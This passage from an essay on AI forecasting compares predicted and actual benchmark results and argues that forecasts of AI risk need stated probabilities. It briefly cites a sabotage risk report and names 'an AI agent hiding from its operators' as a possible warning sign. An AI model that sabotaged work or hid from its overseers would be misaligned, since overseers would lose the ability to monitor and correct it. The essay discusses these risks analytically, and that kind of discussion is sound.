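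Some of the corrections went too far. Murphy was wrong to say that the program had decided to learn, but right that nobody had written the rules of chemistry into it. "Something is coming" was a forecast, so it could not yet be false in 2023, and AI's progress since has made it look reasonable. Anyone who thought of language models as "a system of averages" would have been badly prepared for what they could do by 2026.

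### Forecasters who expected too little

Since then, many forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

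The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found a similar pattern in a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The table combines examples from both.

| Event or measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
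| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Solution of a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

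"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7 percent. The same group was fairly close on two other tests and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. Todd also chose which predictions to score, including his own, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

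Test scores can exaggerate what AI does in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts implied, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on total output or employment so far, but adds that he and most other forecasters had expected none by now.

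This record should make people wary of confident reassurance about what AI cannot do. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy", and that the kind of progress in mathematics Schmidt predicted then followed. Failed reassurances should reduce credibility too, as they apparently do in weather forecasting. Lim and colleagues cite research in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the weather service.

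### Why being right about ability is not being right about danger

Suppose two forecasters both give a 50 percent chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything by 2030. One thinks such an AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 1 percent. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are therefore 10 percent and 0.5 percent. If such an AI does exist by 2030, those estimates double to 20 percent and 1 percent. Both forecasters were equally right about AI's capabilities, but they still disagree by a factor of 20 about the risk of catastrophe.

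They disagree about whether such a system would pursue harmful goals, whether people would notice in time, and whether defences would hold. A mathematics test doesn't measure any of these. Faster progress can still increase the danger because it leaves less time to prepare, so the forecasts that underestimated its speed are a reason to start safety work sooner.

The tournament partly tested whether good short-term forecasters have better judgement about extinction. With 38 of its 172 questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were and how worried they were about long-term risks. But only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the groups of participants had very similar scores, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. More questions resolve in 2030.

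### Low risk now, high risk later

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe was very low, though not completely negligible. A year later, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but wrote that current models posed little risk. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried, Axios reported.

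These statements are compatible if the danger is growing. Suppose this year's models have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk doubles every year as models become more capable. The risk would be about 5 percent in the tenth year and about 10 percent over the whole decade. A company could honestly call this year's risk very low while its researchers were frightened of the models they expected to build later.

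The public is likely to hear a contradiction because both statements come from the same company and are about "AI", and headlines like those in September often don't distinguish present models from future ones. The word "low" adds to the confusion. In the example, the risk in the fifth year is still under 0.2 percent, which sounds small, but few people would accept that much risk of an event that kills everyone. Companies could avoid some of this confusion by publishing the number they mean by "low" and the level of risk at which they would stop.

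If Anthropic's researchers expect later models to be this dangerous, people are entitled to ask why the company is working towards them. Anthropic answers that less careful developers would otherwise lead. That is a claim about competition, and a low risk rating for today's model doesn't support it.

A rising risk is also very hard to test by waiting. In the same example, the total risk over the first five years is only about 0.3 percent, so five years without a disaster should barely change anyone's mind. Someone who believes the risk is rising this way needs to say what other evidence would show that it isn't.

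### How to warn without losing credibility

Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but still thought members of Congress should hear them. Dario Amodei's botnet warning gave a date and a scale, so he would have needed to add only a probability to make it easier to appraise. Readers could then have compared it with other forecasts and, after September 2027, added the result to his record. A probability would not make his judgement more accurate, and it might look more scientific than it is, so he would need to explain what it was based on.

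Advance signs are most useful for dangers that may be years away. The AI Futures Project publishes the assumptions behind its forecasts along with its revisions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already doubling the speed of programming work, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He acknowledged that a METR study had found a much smaller gain, and explained why he thought its figure was too low. Readers who doubt the forecast can check these estimates, and if the gains in speed level off, Kokotajlo should move his predicted dates later.

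Those signs concern how fast AI improves, so they don't show whether it is dangerous. To test that, a forecaster could name events such as an AI agent hiding from its operators outside a test, or a safety method that keeps working as models become more capable. Naming them beforehand makes it harder to treat every later event as confirmation of the forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of who was accurate. It cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which machine learning researchers improved in the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Given the tournament result on extinction, such a record would be more useful for deciding whom to believe about next year's models than about extinction.

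Corrections matter most when they reach the people who heard the original claim. The intelligence agencies corrected the missile estimates in a secret document, and Murphy defended his post, though a one-sentence correction would have fixed it. Todd, by contrast, published his forecasting misses under his own name, including the 7 percent chance he had given to AI solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

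People who dismiss the danger can follow the same practices. Trump could say how likely he thinks a disaster is and what an AI system would have to do before he stopped calling the risk a hoax. Mike Johnson could say how soon a moratorium would let China overtake America, and how long a delay he thinks would be safe for the country.
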